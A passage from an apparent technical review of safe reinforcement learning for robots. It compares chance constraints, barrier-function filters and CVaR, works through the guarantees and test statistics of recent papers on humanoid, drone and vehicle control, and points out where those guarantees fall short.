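$$p \le \sum_{t=0}^{T} \mathbb{P}(s_t \in F) = \mathbb{E}[N],$$

In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) stated the resulting constraint, $\mathbb{E}[N] \le \delta$, as a limit on the fraction of steps that may be unsafe, which can be at most $\delta/(T+1)$ on average.

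The constraint becomes stricter the longer entries last. If an entry lasts $m$ steps on average, then $\mathbb{E}[N] = mp$ and the constraint allows only $p \le \delta/m$. The drone has a budget of 5 per cent and chooses 100 actions a second, so if its entries last ten steps, or a tenth of a second, the allowed entry probability is 0.5 per cent. If it chose 200 actions a second and flew the same path, the allowed probability would halve to 0.25 per cent.

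Chen and colleagues show that this replacement lowers the return by at most $\hat\lambda\,\delta\,T/(T+1)$, where $\hat\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier for the limit on the share of unsafe steps. At $\delta = 0$ the loss is zero, because never entering and having no unsafe steps are the same requirement.

For positive $\delta$ the bound can be very loose. Suppose the factory robot has episodes of 500 steps, a limit of 0.05, and entries on route D that last ten steps. Under a direct limit on $p$, an equal mix of C and D earns 9.5, as before. Under the replacement, the robot can take D in only a twentieth of its episodes and earns 9.05. It loses 0.45, most of the gain from the permitted risk, but the bound is about 25 because the proof compares the robot with one that may spend 5 per cent of all its steps in the zone.

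The humanoid and the drone trained on a smoothed version of the step count. An unsafe step adds $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ to the count. A safe step subtracts an amount that is zero at the edge of the region and approaches $\delta/(T+1)$ far from it, which gives the policy some reason to keep its distance. For the humanoid, $\delta$ is 0.1 and an episode has 500 steps, so one unsafe step adds about as much as ten whole episodes of safe steps can subtract. The smoothed value of a state is never lower than its value in the plain count, so the union bound still applies.

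Discounting does weaken it. Mestres and colleagues show that with a discount factor $\gamma$ the constraint guarantees only

$$p \le \delta\kappa, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{k=0}^{T}\gamma^{-k}.$$

They say the excess vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1, which is true for a fixed episode length, but all their experiments use $\gamma = 0.99$. Over the humanoid's 500 steps, $\kappa$ is about 30 and the guarantee is $p \le 3$. Over the drone's 1,000 steps, it is $p \le 115$. Since a probability can't exceed 1, neither bound excludes anything. To keep the excess to about a tenth of $\delta$ for the humanoid, $\gamma$ would have to be about 0.9996.

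The implementation probably does better than this bound. It averages discounted costs from every step in the batch, and successive batches cover different parts of an episode, so a late entry counts about as much as an early one. This comes close to limiting the undiscounted share of unsafe steps, although the theorem doesn't cover it.

### Squatting, crawling, walking and flying

The humanoid is a Unitree G1, a commercial robot. In simulation, the policy sets target positions for its joints 50 times a second, and an episode lasts ten seconds. There were three tasks, each with its own safe set:

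| Task | The robot must keep |
|---|---|
| Walking | base at least 0.67 m high; roll within 0.35 and pitch within 0.5 radians; centre of pressure between the feet's contact points |
| Squatting | base at least 0.4 m high |
| Crawling | base and head at most 0.2 m high |

The drone, a Crazyflie, must hover at a target that changes every five seconds. Its arena contains a varying number of obstacles, some moving at random and others heading for the drone. The forbidden region includes everything within 0.1 metres of an obstacle or the arena's edge.

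The algorithm first computes an ordinary PPO update. If that update satisfies the estimated constraint, the algorithm applies it. If not, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest update that does, and shortens the replacement if it would change the policy too much. Each configuration ran with five random seeds. The reported violation rate is the share of episodes with at least one unsafe step, so it estimates $p$ directly, even though training used the step count.

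In all three humanoid tasks, plain PPO with the same task reward violated the limits far more often than the constrained method. For walking, the constrained method reached a comparable reward by the end of training. For squatting and crawling, it learned the motions while respecting the height limits. Plain PPO is a weak baseline because its reward contained no safety term.

The squatting task had the full set of comparisons. The new method was safer than CPO, which limits average cost, and performed the task better. It was also safer than PPO-Lagrangian at a very similar reward. But it had no clear advantage over PPO with a suitably weighted safety penalty in the reward, which achieved similar safety and performance.

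This is roughly what theory predicts. Paternain and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently rich class of policies, penalties and limits on average unsafe time give the same set of best trade-offs. Each of those trade-offs has a suitable penalty weight, but it can't be determined from the reward beforehand. They also warn that a large weight can produce a policy that is safe because it never attempts the task. Mestres and colleagues had to try several weights for squatting, and found that the right one depended heavily on the task.

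The drone task was a harder test of penalties. Plain PPO already had penalties for entering the margin around an obstacle, for being on course to enter it within half a second, and for colliding. It still committed more violations in exchange for a higher return. Larger penalties made its training unstable, although more careful tuning might have helped. The constrained method kept violations low throughout training and achieved a comparable return.

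Mestres and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method has no penalty weight, and say that its constants needed little tuning on the drone. But $\alpha$ was 0.1 for the drone and 0.00002 for the humanoid, a factor of 5,000, so an engineer with a new robot would still have to choose a value. The engineer can at least state in advance what $\delta$ means.

Both policies then ran on the real robots without further training. The drone avoided obstacles, including two that approached it, and stayed in the arena. These demonstrations show that the skills transfer from simulation, but without a count of trials and violations, they give no estimate of $p$ on the real robots.

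### How far the guarantee reaches

Mestres and colleagues admit that the experiments do not meet the theorem's conditions on the number of episodes and the step sizes. PPO and the learned cost estimates also introduce biases that the researchers have not tightly bounded. For crawling, they lowered the height limit from 0.3 to 0.2 metres during training, but their analysis applies only while the limit is fixed.

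The humanoid's settings show how large the gap is. Each update used 4,096 fragments of 24 steps, with each fragment lasting less than half a second. With $\alpha = 0.00002$ and $h = 0.5$, the guaranteed reduction in an initial violation is one part in 100,000 per update. Learning to squat took about 6,000 updates, so the theorem would guarantee removing only about 6 per cent of the initial violation. The term for gradient errors multiplies $e_\nabla^2$ by at least 25,000, so an error of 0.01 adds at least 2.5 to the bound. The real robot did much better than the theorem guarantees, so the evidence for its safety is the measured violation rate.

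The constants are less extreme for the drone. The guaranteed excess halves about every 46 updates, and the same gradient error would add at least 0.0005. It is unknown whether the actual error was that small.

### Certificates from data

Two other papers from 2026 try to calculate an upper limit on the violation probability, so that the designer does not have to rely on the training curve.

Lu and Yi do this for problems with a finite number of states and actions. Their certificate is a table that gives the probability of exceeding the safety budget for each state, remaining budget and time. Each value is the average of the values one step later, so a computer can fill in the table backwards from the end. For a forbidden region and episodes of fixed length, the remaining budget has only two possible values, and the table gives the probability of entering the region. Their own setting has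 no time limit, and their method reserves part of the budget for costs after its cutoff, so a budget of zero fails immediately.

If the transition probabilities are unknown, the algorithm samples every action in every state and works out which probabilities are compatible with the results. It then fills in the table with the worst of these. The same samples work for every policy at once, including one the algorithm chooses after seeing them.

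Ruling out rare entries with confidence still takes many samples. In a problem with 1,000 state-action pairs, each with two possible next states, an agent might try one action 1,000 times without entering the region. At 95 per cent confidence, the certificate must still allow for an entry probability of up to 0.017 for that action. These allowances add up over a long episode.

Lu and Yi tested the method on a simulated battery in a small power grid, where the total line overload could exceed its budget in at most 15 per cent of episodes. With 5,000 samples per state-action pair, all 60 trials found the best policy in the class. The comparison method limited the average overload to 15 per cent of the budget, which also guarantees the chance constraint, but it returned no policy at any tested size up to 10,000 samples. With a perfect model, it would have earned only about 0.2 per cent less.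 The certificate's guarantee assumes that a planner can solve the resulting optimisation problem, which may be hard. The method also relies on a table of state-action pairs, which does not work for a humanoid with continuous joint angles.

Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, handle continuous states. They look for a non-negative function $B$ that is at most $\eta$ at the start, at least $\nu$ in the forbidden region, and rises by at most $c$ per step on average. Then

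$$p \le \frac{\eta + cT}{\nu}.$$

This is because $B$ plus the rise still allowed in the remaining steps cannot increase on average. This sum starts at $\eta + cT$ and is at least $\nu$ on entry, so $p\nu$ cannot exceed $\eta + cT$. The barrier function $B$ is high in the forbidden region, whereas barrier functions in robot control are usually high in the safe region.

The agent builds $B$ during training as a weighted sum of bumps centred on states it has visited. It estimates how $B$ changes in one step by averaging over similar past transitions, and allows a margin for estimation error. When the current action looks unsafe, the algorithm replaces it with the closest action that a simple local model predicts to be safe.

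| Task | Guaranteed probability of staying safe | Violations in training | Return (best baseline) | Average safety cost in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 0.972 | 24 | 1,000 (1,000) | 0 |
| Hopper | 0.958 | 5,250 | 3,204 (2,992) | 0 |
| Walker | 0.915 | 7,289 | 3,820 (2,042) | 0 |
| Humanoid | 0.872 | 923 | 5,483 (5,470) | 0 |
| Ant | 0.729 | 105,113 | 5,820 (1,404) | 0 |
| Pendulum | 0.643 | 4,211 | −165 (−120) | 7.8 |
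| Mountain car | 0.572 | 342 | 93 (94) | 18.2 |

The returns are good on the larger robots, but the guarantees are weak. For the humanoid, the certificate allows an entry in up to 12.8 per cent of episodes. This is partly because the episodes are long. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\nu = 1$, an average rise of only 0.0001 per step gives a bound of 0.11 over 1,000 steps.

The calculation may also be wrong. The bound needs a value of $c$ that holds in every state, so the formula should take the largest value over states. Majumdar and colleagues instead print a minimum over states of a maximum over actions, and the resulting value may hold in one state but fail in others. If the code follows the printed formula, the probabilities in the table may be too high.

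The zeros in the last column are weak evidence that the policies stay out of the forbidden region. Every average cost and episode length in the paper's test results is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests that each policy was tested in only five episodes. If none of the five had a violation, the entry probability could still be as high as 0.45, at 95 per cent confidence.

### How many trials are enough

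Counting entries in test episodes needs no model and no assumption about the policy. If a policy has entry probability $p$, the chance of $n$ independent episodes without an entry is $(1-p)^n$. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that $p \le p_0$, the tester needs $(1-p_0)^n \le 0.05$, or

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p_0)}.$$

For $p_0 = 0.001$ this gives 2,995 episodes without an entry, or a little over eight hours of flying in ten-second episodes. The drone's actual budget of 0.05 requires only 59 flights, or about ten minutes, and the humanoid's budget of 0.1 requires 29 runs, so hardware tests could have checked both budgets.

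Simulation makes it easy to run enough episodes. The drone trained in 8,192 simulated arenas at once, so one episode in each without an entry would show that $p$ is below about 0.0004. But that bound applies only to the simulator, with its simulated gusts and delays.

A policy must be considerably safer than the threshold to be likely to pass such a test. A drone with $p = 0.0005$, half the threshold, completes 2,995 flights without an entry only 22 per cent of the time. The tester can allow one entry, but must decide this beforehand and run about 4,740 flights. Continuing after a failure until the results look acceptable would invalidate the 95 per cent confidence level.

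Choosing among policies causes a similar problem. Suppose an engineer tests 20 policies that all have $p = 0.001$ and keeps any that passes. Each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. Lu and Yi's second algorithm, which needs no model, avoids this by choosing one candidate before testing it on fresh episodes. If the candidate fails, the algorithm reports that the question is unresolved. Their formula for the number of test episodes suits moderate limits, but for a limit of 0.001 it gives about 1.8 million, because it uses a general inequality that does not account for how rare entries are.

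No number of clean episodes can show that a policy satisfies the hard constraint, because after $n$ of them the upper limit on its probability of entry is still about $3/n$. A policy that enters the forbidden region once in a billion episodes would almost certainly pass the test with 2,995 flights.

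## Barrier functions: training a humanoid robot to respect limits

Test episodes cannot prove that a robot will never enter the forbidden region, so an engineer needs an argument that covers every step the robot could take. Barrier functions provide one by limiting how much of its safety margin the robot may use in a single step.

### A speed limit that falls with distance

A barrier function $h$ gives every state a number, which is non-negative in the safe set and negative in the forbidden region. For a robot near a restricted zone, a natural choice is its distance from the zone. The robot may then choose only actions that satisfy

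$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-a)\,h(s_t)$$

for a fixed $a$ between 0 and 1.

A short induction proves that this is enough. Suppose the robot starts in the safe set, so $h(s_0) \ge 0$, and suppose that $h(s_t) \ge (1-a)^t h(s_0)$ after $t$ steps, which is true at $t = 0$. The condition then gives

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-a)\,h(s_t) \ge (1-a)^{t+1} h(s_0).$$

The inequality therefore holds at every step. Its right side is never negative, so the robot never leaves the safe set.

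When $h$ is the distance to the zone, $a$ is the largest share of the remaining distance that the robot may cover in one time step. If $a = 0.2$ and a time step lasts 0.1 seconds, a robot 2 metres from the zone may move 0.4 metres closer, a speed of 4 metres per second. At 0.5 metres it may approach at no more than 1 metre per second. A robot that starts 2 metres away and always moves as fast as allowed is 21 centimetres away after one second and 2 centimetres away after two, but it never reaches the zone. With $a = 1$ it could reach the edge in one time step, and with $a = 0$ it could never move closer.

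The proof covers only the moments at which the robot acts, so a fast robot could still pass through a corner of the forbidden zone between two steps.

### Correcting an action as little as possible

A learned policy doesn't know about this speed limit, so a filter can check each action and replace it if necessary. Let $v_\pi$ be the velocity that the policy proposes, $\Delta t$ the length of a step and $\alpha = a/\Delta t$. The filter looks for the velocity $v$ closest to $v_\pi$ that satisfies

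$$\nabla h \cdot v \ge -\alpha h.$$

The gradient $\nabla h$ points away from the zone, so the left side is the rate at which the distance grows. If $v_\pi$ satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise the answer is

$$v = v_\pi + \frac{-\alpha h - \nabla h \cdot v_\pi}{\lVert \nabla h \rVert^2}\,\nabla h.$$

The smallest change to the velocity that raises $\nabla h \cdot v$ by a given amount is along $\nabla h$, and the fraction makes that change just large enough to satisfy the constraint. Suppose the robot is 0.5 metres from the zone and the policy outputs a velocity of 3 metres per second towards it and 1 metre per second sideways. With $\alpha = 2$ per second, the filter cuts the approach speed to 1 metre per second and keeps the sideways speed.

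Without the sideways part, the filter would bring the robot almost to a halt in front of the zone, even if its goal lay just on the other side. The robot would obey the prohibition but fail at its task. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists such deadlocks among the open problems of hard barrier filters.

The formula treats $h$ as a straight slope over one step, which introduces a small error. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, show that

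$$h(s_k) \ge (1 - \alpha\Delta t)^k h(s_0) - \frac{\mu}{\alpha \Delta t},$$

where $\mu$ is the largest error in a single step. Since $\mu$ shrinks faster than $\Delta t$, the last term vanishes as the steps get shorter. For example, a robot driving at 1 metre per second along the inside of a circular fence with a radius of 5 metres could end up about 5 millimetres outside with steps of 0.1 seconds. With steps of 0.005 seconds, as in the paper's humanoid simulations, the figure is a quarter of a millimetre.

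### Training with the filter on, running with it off

Yang and colleagues use the filter during training and then remove it. They argue that noisy estimates of the robot's state make a filter hard to run on real hardware. In training, the policy proposes a velocity, the filter corrects it, and the simulated robot carries out the corrected version. On top of its task reward, the policy receives a barrier reward:

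$$r_{\text{barrier}} = \min\big(\nabla h \cdot v_\pi + \alpha h,\; 0\big) + \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert v_\pi - v\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right) - 1.$$

Both parts are zero when the filter has nothing to correct. Otherwise, the minimum penalises the policy by the amount it exceeds the speed limit, and the exponential part falls towards −1 as the correction grows. In the example above, the proposal was 2 metres per second too fast, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ the penalty is 2 from the minimum and almost 1 from the exponential part. The policy receives this penalty well before it enters the region, whereas the entry indicator that tended to stall training for Mestres and colleagues changes only on entry.

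The reward is included because a filter alone corrects the policy's mistakes without training it to avoid them. Half a metre from the zone, for example, the filter reduces a proposed speed of 3 metres per second to 1 metre per second and leaves a proposal of 1 metre per second unchanged. Both proposals receive the same task reward, so training doesn't favour the slower one.

To separate the two effects, Yang and colleagues trained a point robot to cross a square field of random obstacles and counted how often it reached its goal in 1,000 new fields.

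| Training | Success with filter on | Success with filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Barrier reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The policy trained with only the filter had come to depend on its corrections, so when the filter was removed, it did worse than a policy trained without one.

The barrier reward accounts for nearly all the improvement at deployment. The success rates of 92.7 and 91.9 per cent are too close to tell apart in 1,000 tests. Yang and colleagues also added random disturbances to the robot's velocity, with a standard deviation of a fifth of its top speed, and here the filter seemed to help. Without a runtime filter, the policy trained with both the filter and the reward succeeded in 91.7 per cent of tests, against 87.6 per cent for the reward alone. The paper gives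 one figure per method, with no spread across training runs. The filter also kept the robot safe during training, which would matter for a robot that learns in the real world.

The policy with neither part is a weak baseline, because its penalty for a collision was only 1, while progress towards the goal earned up to 20 per step. The barrier reward had a weight of 100. A designer using this method still has to choose a penalty weight, although the penalty now applies to approaching too fast as well as to entry.

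The invariance proof no longer applies once the filter is off. The success rates don't separate collisions from episodes that ran out of time, but if all the failures were collisions, the policy with both parts had an entry probability of about 7 per cent. That would exceed the drone's 5 per cent budget from the previous section. Even the 1 per cent of failures with the filter on may include collisions. In this task $h$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall, so its gradient jumps when two obstacles are equally near, and the theorem requires a smooth $h$. In a narrow gap, the filter could steer the robot away from one obstacle and let it hit the other.

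### Obstacles and stairs

Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1, the humanoid that Mestres and colleagues also used. Its policy sets target positions for 12 leg and hip joints 50 times a second. There were two tasks, each with its own barrier:

- **Obstacles.** The barrier $h$ is the gap between the robot and the nearest obstacle, both simplified to cylinders. The robot must keep clear even when its operator commands it to walk straight into one.
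- **Stairs.** The barrier is the horizontal distance from the swinging foot to the front of the next step, so that the robot doesn't catch its toe.

The trained policy ran on the real robot without a filter or further training. A depth camera located obstacles, and the robot changed its velocity to avoid them even when commanded otherwise. On stairs, it could not see the ground and relied on its joint sensors. It climbed 14-centimetre steps made from wooden pallets, outdoor concrete steps of 14 and 15 centimetres, and indoor steps of 30 centimetres. The robot clipped its feet on the 30-centimetre steps and stumbled when it used a policy without the barrier changes.

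The step heights measure task performance fairly well. For safety, the paper only shows $h$ along individual runs and doesn't count trials or collisions, so the experiments give no estimate of $p$ on the hardware. The barrier may also not be the only reason for the high steps, because the reward included a penalty on foot forces and a target foot height that depended on the step ahead. The paper doesn't make clear whether the comparison policy had these too.

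### What an engineer has to verify

The induction relies on the model predicting the next state correctly, on $h$ being negative throughout the forbidden region, and on every state with $h \ge 0$ having an admissible action. An admissible action is one that the motors can deliver and that satisfies the condition.

Distance fails the last requirement for a robot with limited brakes. Take the earlier robot that is half a metre from the zone, moves towards it at 2 metres per second and can slow by 2 metres per second each second. The filter would demand 1 metre per second, which the brakes can't reach in a tenth of a second. A valid choice for this robot is

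$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{4},$$

the distance $d$ minus the stopping distance at speed $v$. Under full braking, the robot loses exactly as much distance as its stopping distance shrinks. So $h$ stays the same, and full braking is always admissible. The robot in the example has $h = -0.5$, which correctly puts it outside the safe set.

Few robots have such a simple formula, so many researchers train a neural network to serve as $h$. They can verify it with solvers searching for a state that breaks the condition, or with bounds on how fast the network's output can change. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) points out that most of these methods assume full knowledge of the system, and that the solvers scale poorly to deep networks because their running time can grow exponentially.

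*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) avoids most of this work. It verifies only a small base set around an equilibrium, where a simple linear controller can hold the system. A neural network, called the backup policy, learns to bring the system into the base set quickly. A state counts as safe if a simulation of the backup policy from that state avoids the forbidden region and reaches the base set within a fixed time. For the factory robot, the backup policy could brake, and the base set could consist of states where the robot stands still outside the zone.

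The robot always has an admissible action at such a state, because it can follow the backup policy. The backup network needs no separate proof, since the simulation shows where it would lead from the current state. The filter permits any action that leaves the robot able to reach safety by following the backup policy, and the main policy trains with the filter as its last layer.

Yun and colleagues tested the method on two tasks in which the robot has to follow a path that leaves the safe set. In one, a simulated vehicle must stay within 1.8 metres of the centre while following a path that swings 2.5 metres to each side. In the other, a quadrotor must stay under a 3-metre ceiling while following a loop that reaches a height of 3.5 metres. They trained each method with ten seeds and ran each resulting policy for 1,000 episodes.

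| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| High penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Lagrange multiplier | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Explicit barrier, filter on | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
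| Hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

Obeying the limit makes some error unavoidable. A vehicle that followed the path exactly up to 1.8 metres and then drove along the limit would have an error of about 0.35 metres. The learned backup comes fairly close to that error, while the explicit barrier keeps the vehicle much further from the path than necessary.

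As in CBF-RL, the policy depended on its filter. Removing the filter from the quadrotor after training left no safe episodes. Adding it only after training kept every episode safe but made tracking 41 to 45 per cent worse. The safety guarantee comes from the filter, and training with the filter improves performance. The guarantee assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that the designer knows them exactly, so the perfect scores don't show that the quadrotor would stay safe in a gust of wind.

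### Learning the barrier and the model

In *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) start with neither a model nor a map of the forbidden region. A simulated laser scanner labels nearby states as safe or unsafe. From these labels the agent learns $h$, and from its own movements it learns several networks that each predict a mean $\mu$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ for the next state. Before acting, it samples plans of 25 or 40 steps and rejects those that violate

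$$h(\mu) - L\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma} \;\ge\; (1-a)\,h(s),$$

where $L$ is the steepest slope that $h$ can have. The term with $L$ allows for the noise that the model predicts.

The model may be wrong, so the plan needs some slack. If the predicted mean is off by at most $\varepsilon_1$ and the predicted spread is too small by at most $\varepsilon_2$, the real system satisfies the barrier condition on average whenever the plan passes the test with at least $L(\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2)$ to spare. Kaypak and colleagues train $h$ to leave such slack, but they have no upper bound on the errors, so the designer can't confirm that it is sufficient. There may also be no admissible action. If five attempts produce no acceptable plan, the agent drops the constraint and tries to regain as much margin as possible. This happened early in training but not in the final tests.

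Those tests covered three simulated vehicles and two tasks, with 1,000 episodes for each combination, and no episode had a violation. These counts alone put the probability of entering a forbidden region below about 0.003 for each combination. The caution sometimes reduced return. When driving in a circle, one vehicle had a return 6 per cent lower than with a planner that used a learned safety classifier, and another had a return 13 per cent lower than with PPO-Lagrangian. Both of these other methods were also free of violations in those cases, but each had violations in others.

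Without a model, the claims become much weaker. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) runs a trained policy for 1,000 episodes and fits two barriers to the states the policy visits, one outlining a cautious estimate of the safe region and the other a generous one. It uses the number of violations to calculate a range for the violation probability at 99.9 per cent confidence. It then continues training from starting states that tend to lead into the gap between the two barriers.

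For a four-legged robot, this narrowed the range from 0.11–0.41 to 0.09–0.18, and for a cart balancing a pole, from 0.21–0.48 to 0.10–0.15. The robot's policy may still break its limits in up to 18 per cent of episodes, which is far from a hard constraint. These ranges also hold only if deployment resembles the sampled episodes.

The formula behind these ranges gives a bound that is too low in at least one case. For a barrier with a single parameter and no observed violations, the bound is zero after any number of episodes. The theorem that Prashant and Easwaran derive the formula from gives 0.007 after 1,000 episodes.

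### Noise with a limit

Suppose that a disturbance can push $h$ at most $w$ below its predicted value in one step. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, show that a robot that keeps to the barrier condition on average then satisfies

$$h(s_t) \ge -\frac{w}{a}$$

at all times, because each old disturbance shrinks by the factor $1-a$ at every step and the total never exceeds $w/a$. The engineer can restore the hard constraint by enlarging the forbidden region by $w/a$. With $w$ of 2 centimetres and $a = 0.2$, the margin is 10 centimetres, and with $a = 0.05$ it is 40.

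Enlarging the region this way is the same as requiring the predicted $h$ to be at least $(1-a)h + w$ at every step. A robot closer than 10 centimetres would have to back away, so its motors must be able to move it back from every state in the safe set.

### Noise without a limit

No safety margin can rule out a violation under Gaussian noise, as Schiffer and Janson's example showed. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) explains that if the noise never fades, a robot that must stay in a bounded safe set will eventually leave it with probability 1, because sooner or later one disturbance will be large enough to push it out in a single step. In an example from the 2024 paper, the robot must stay within 1 of the centre. It can choose any next position, but noise with a standard deviation of 1 then shifts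 it. Even if it always aims for the centre, it has about a 32 per cent chance of leaving at each step.

Researchers therefore turn to the probability of leaving within a fixed number of steps $K$, which *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) calls a promising approach for such systems. The barrier condition now has to hold on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[h(s_{t+1}) \mid \text{history}] \ge (1-a)\,h(s_t).$$

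If this is true at every step up to $K$, and if $h$ never exceeds some number $B$ in any state, then

$$p_K \le 1 - \frac{h(s_0)}{B}(1-a)^K.$$

The proof applies the argument behind Majumdar and colleagues' certificate to the quantity $B - (1-a)^{K-t}h(s_t)$, which is never negative and does not rise on average. This quantity starts at $B - (1-a)^K h(s_0)$ and is above $B$ in the forbidden region, so the bound is its starting value divided by $B$.

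The bound on the probability of entering the zone weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. Let $h$ be the distance from the zone, capped at 2 metres, and suppose the robot starts 2 metres away with $a = 0.2$. The bound is 20 per cent after one step, 89 per cent after ten and 99 per cent after twenty. To keep it below 5 per cent for ten seconds, $a$ would have to be about 0.0005, which allows an approach speed of 1 centimetre per second from 2 metres away.

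These limits are so high partly because the formula ignores the size of the noise. The 2024 paper derives a tighter bound from the variance of $h$ and the largest possible drop below its prediction. Gaussian noise has no largest drop, so Kaypak and colleagues choose a cut-off $w$ and add the probability of exceeding it. If $\sigma$ bounds the effect of Gaussian noise on $h$ in one step, then for any $w > 0$

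$$p_K \le \left(\frac{\xi^2}{\lambda + \xi^2}\right)^{\lambda + \xi^2} e^{\lambda} + K e^{-w^2/(2\sigma^2)},$$

with

$$\lambda = \frac{(1-a)^K h(s_0)}{w}, \qquad \xi^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{w^2}\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}(1-a)^{2i}.$$

This bound also requires the average barrier condition to hold at every step, and a bounded $h$ whose slope has a known limit. For the robot that starts 2 metres away, with $\sigma$ of 2 centimetres and the best choice of $w$, the bound is about 0.7 per cent over ten steps but 85 per cent over twenty. Much of that increase reflects real danger, because a robot that uses its full allowance is only 2 centimetres from the zone after twenty steps, and an ordinary disturbance can push it in.

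Kaypak and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a simulated car. Their bound stayed close to zero over 25 steps (half a second) but rose near the walls over 40 and 50 steps. The 2024 bound stayed near 1 throughout. The car had no violations in tests of 1,000 steps or more, so it was much safer than either bound could prove.

With noise, the filter also has to calculate the average of $h$ rather than $h$ at the predicted average position. In a corridor with $h = 1 - y^2$, where $y$ is the distance from the centre line, the average of $h$ is lower by exactly the variance of $y$, so a filter that checks only the average position would let the robot drive too close to the edge. A stricter filter can replace the average of $h$ with its CVaR.

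An engineer can also use the bound to choose $a$. *SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) fixes an acceptable risk and a number of steps, then solves for the decay rate. Its filter stays on at deployment and adjusts the velocity commands sent to the G1's walking policy, using a model of the robot's tracking errors trained on recordings of real walks. With the filter, the robot walked among pedestrians outdoors and avoided them using only its own sensors. The guarantee depends on a variance estimated from those recordings and on the longest step the robot takes, so it might not cover an unusual stumble. It also covers only the chosen number of steps. A risk of at most 1 per cent over each stretch of ten steps still allows a risk of up to 63 per cent over a hundred such stretches.

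## Limiting the worst outcomes: conditional value at risk in crowded navigation

A limit on the entry probability counts all entries equally, whether a robot brushes past a person at walking pace or hits them at full speed. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost in a chosen worst fraction of cases, also reflects how bad the violations are. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) surveys the use of CVaR in planning and control. It places CVaR between planning for the worst case, which may leave a rescue robot with no path through rubble, and planning for the average, which may expose the robot to rare disasters.

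### Averaging the worst fraction

Let $C$ be the safety cost of an episode and $\varepsilon$ the worst fraction of interest. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed for investment portfolios that

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) = \min_z \Big\{ z + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(0, C - z)] \Big\}.$$

Raising $z$ by a centimetre adds a centimetre to the first term and subtracts $\mathbb{P}(C > z)/\varepsilon$ centimetres from the second. These changes balance when the cost exceeds $z$ with probability $\varepsilon$. The second term is then the average excess over $z$ in the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of outcomes, so the sum is the average cost of those outcomes.

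Suppose that in 100 crossings a robot stays out of the restricted zone 90 times, intrudes by 10 centimetres six times and by 50 centimetres four times. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the worst five crossings are the four deep intrusions and one shallow one, which average 42 centimetres. The expression in brackets is 52 at $z = 0$, 42 at $z = 10$ and 50 at $z = 50$, so the minimum is also 42.

Averaging every crossing with an intrusion of at least 10 centimetres would give 26, because it would include all six shallow ones. Rockafellar and Uryasev avoided such ties by assuming a distribution without jumps, and *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* later extended the theory to discrete losses. The entry indicator requires that extension because it takes only two values.

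For $z$ between 0 and 1, the expression for the entry indicator is $z + p(1-z)/\varepsilon$. This is a straight line in $z$, so its minimum is at one end, either $p/\varepsilon$ at $z = 0$ or 1 at $z = 1$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(I) = \min(1,\; p/\varepsilon).$$

A limit $L$ below 1 means $p \le \varepsilon L$, and a limit of 0 is the hard constraint. Unlike a dispersion measure, CVaR never falls when the robot enters more often, but it can stop rising. Route D, with $p = 0.1$, has a CVaR of 0.5 at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and of 1 at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the same as route B, which enters every time. If an agent started at $p = 0.6$ with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, its CVaR would not improve until its entry probability fell below 0.05.

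If all entries are equally forbidden, CVaR only adds a second parameter to the chance constraint. For example, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ with $L = 0.25$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ with $L = 0.5$ both require $p \le 0.05$.

### When violations differ in size

Suppose two robots each enter the zone in 5 per cent of crossings, one by 2 centimetres and the other by 50. Both satisfy a chance constraint with $\delta = 0.05$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the CVaR of the depth is 1 centimetre for the first and 25 for the second. A designer could also apply CVaR to the speed of impact.

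*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) reports a case like this from a simulated navigation task with two hazards. One policy kept its safety cost within a budget of 25 in 94 of 100 test episodes, but its ten worst episodes averaged 116. The six episodes over budget must have averaged at least about 177. This policy would satisfy a rule that lets a tenth of episodes exceed the budget, but it would violate a CVaR limit of 25.

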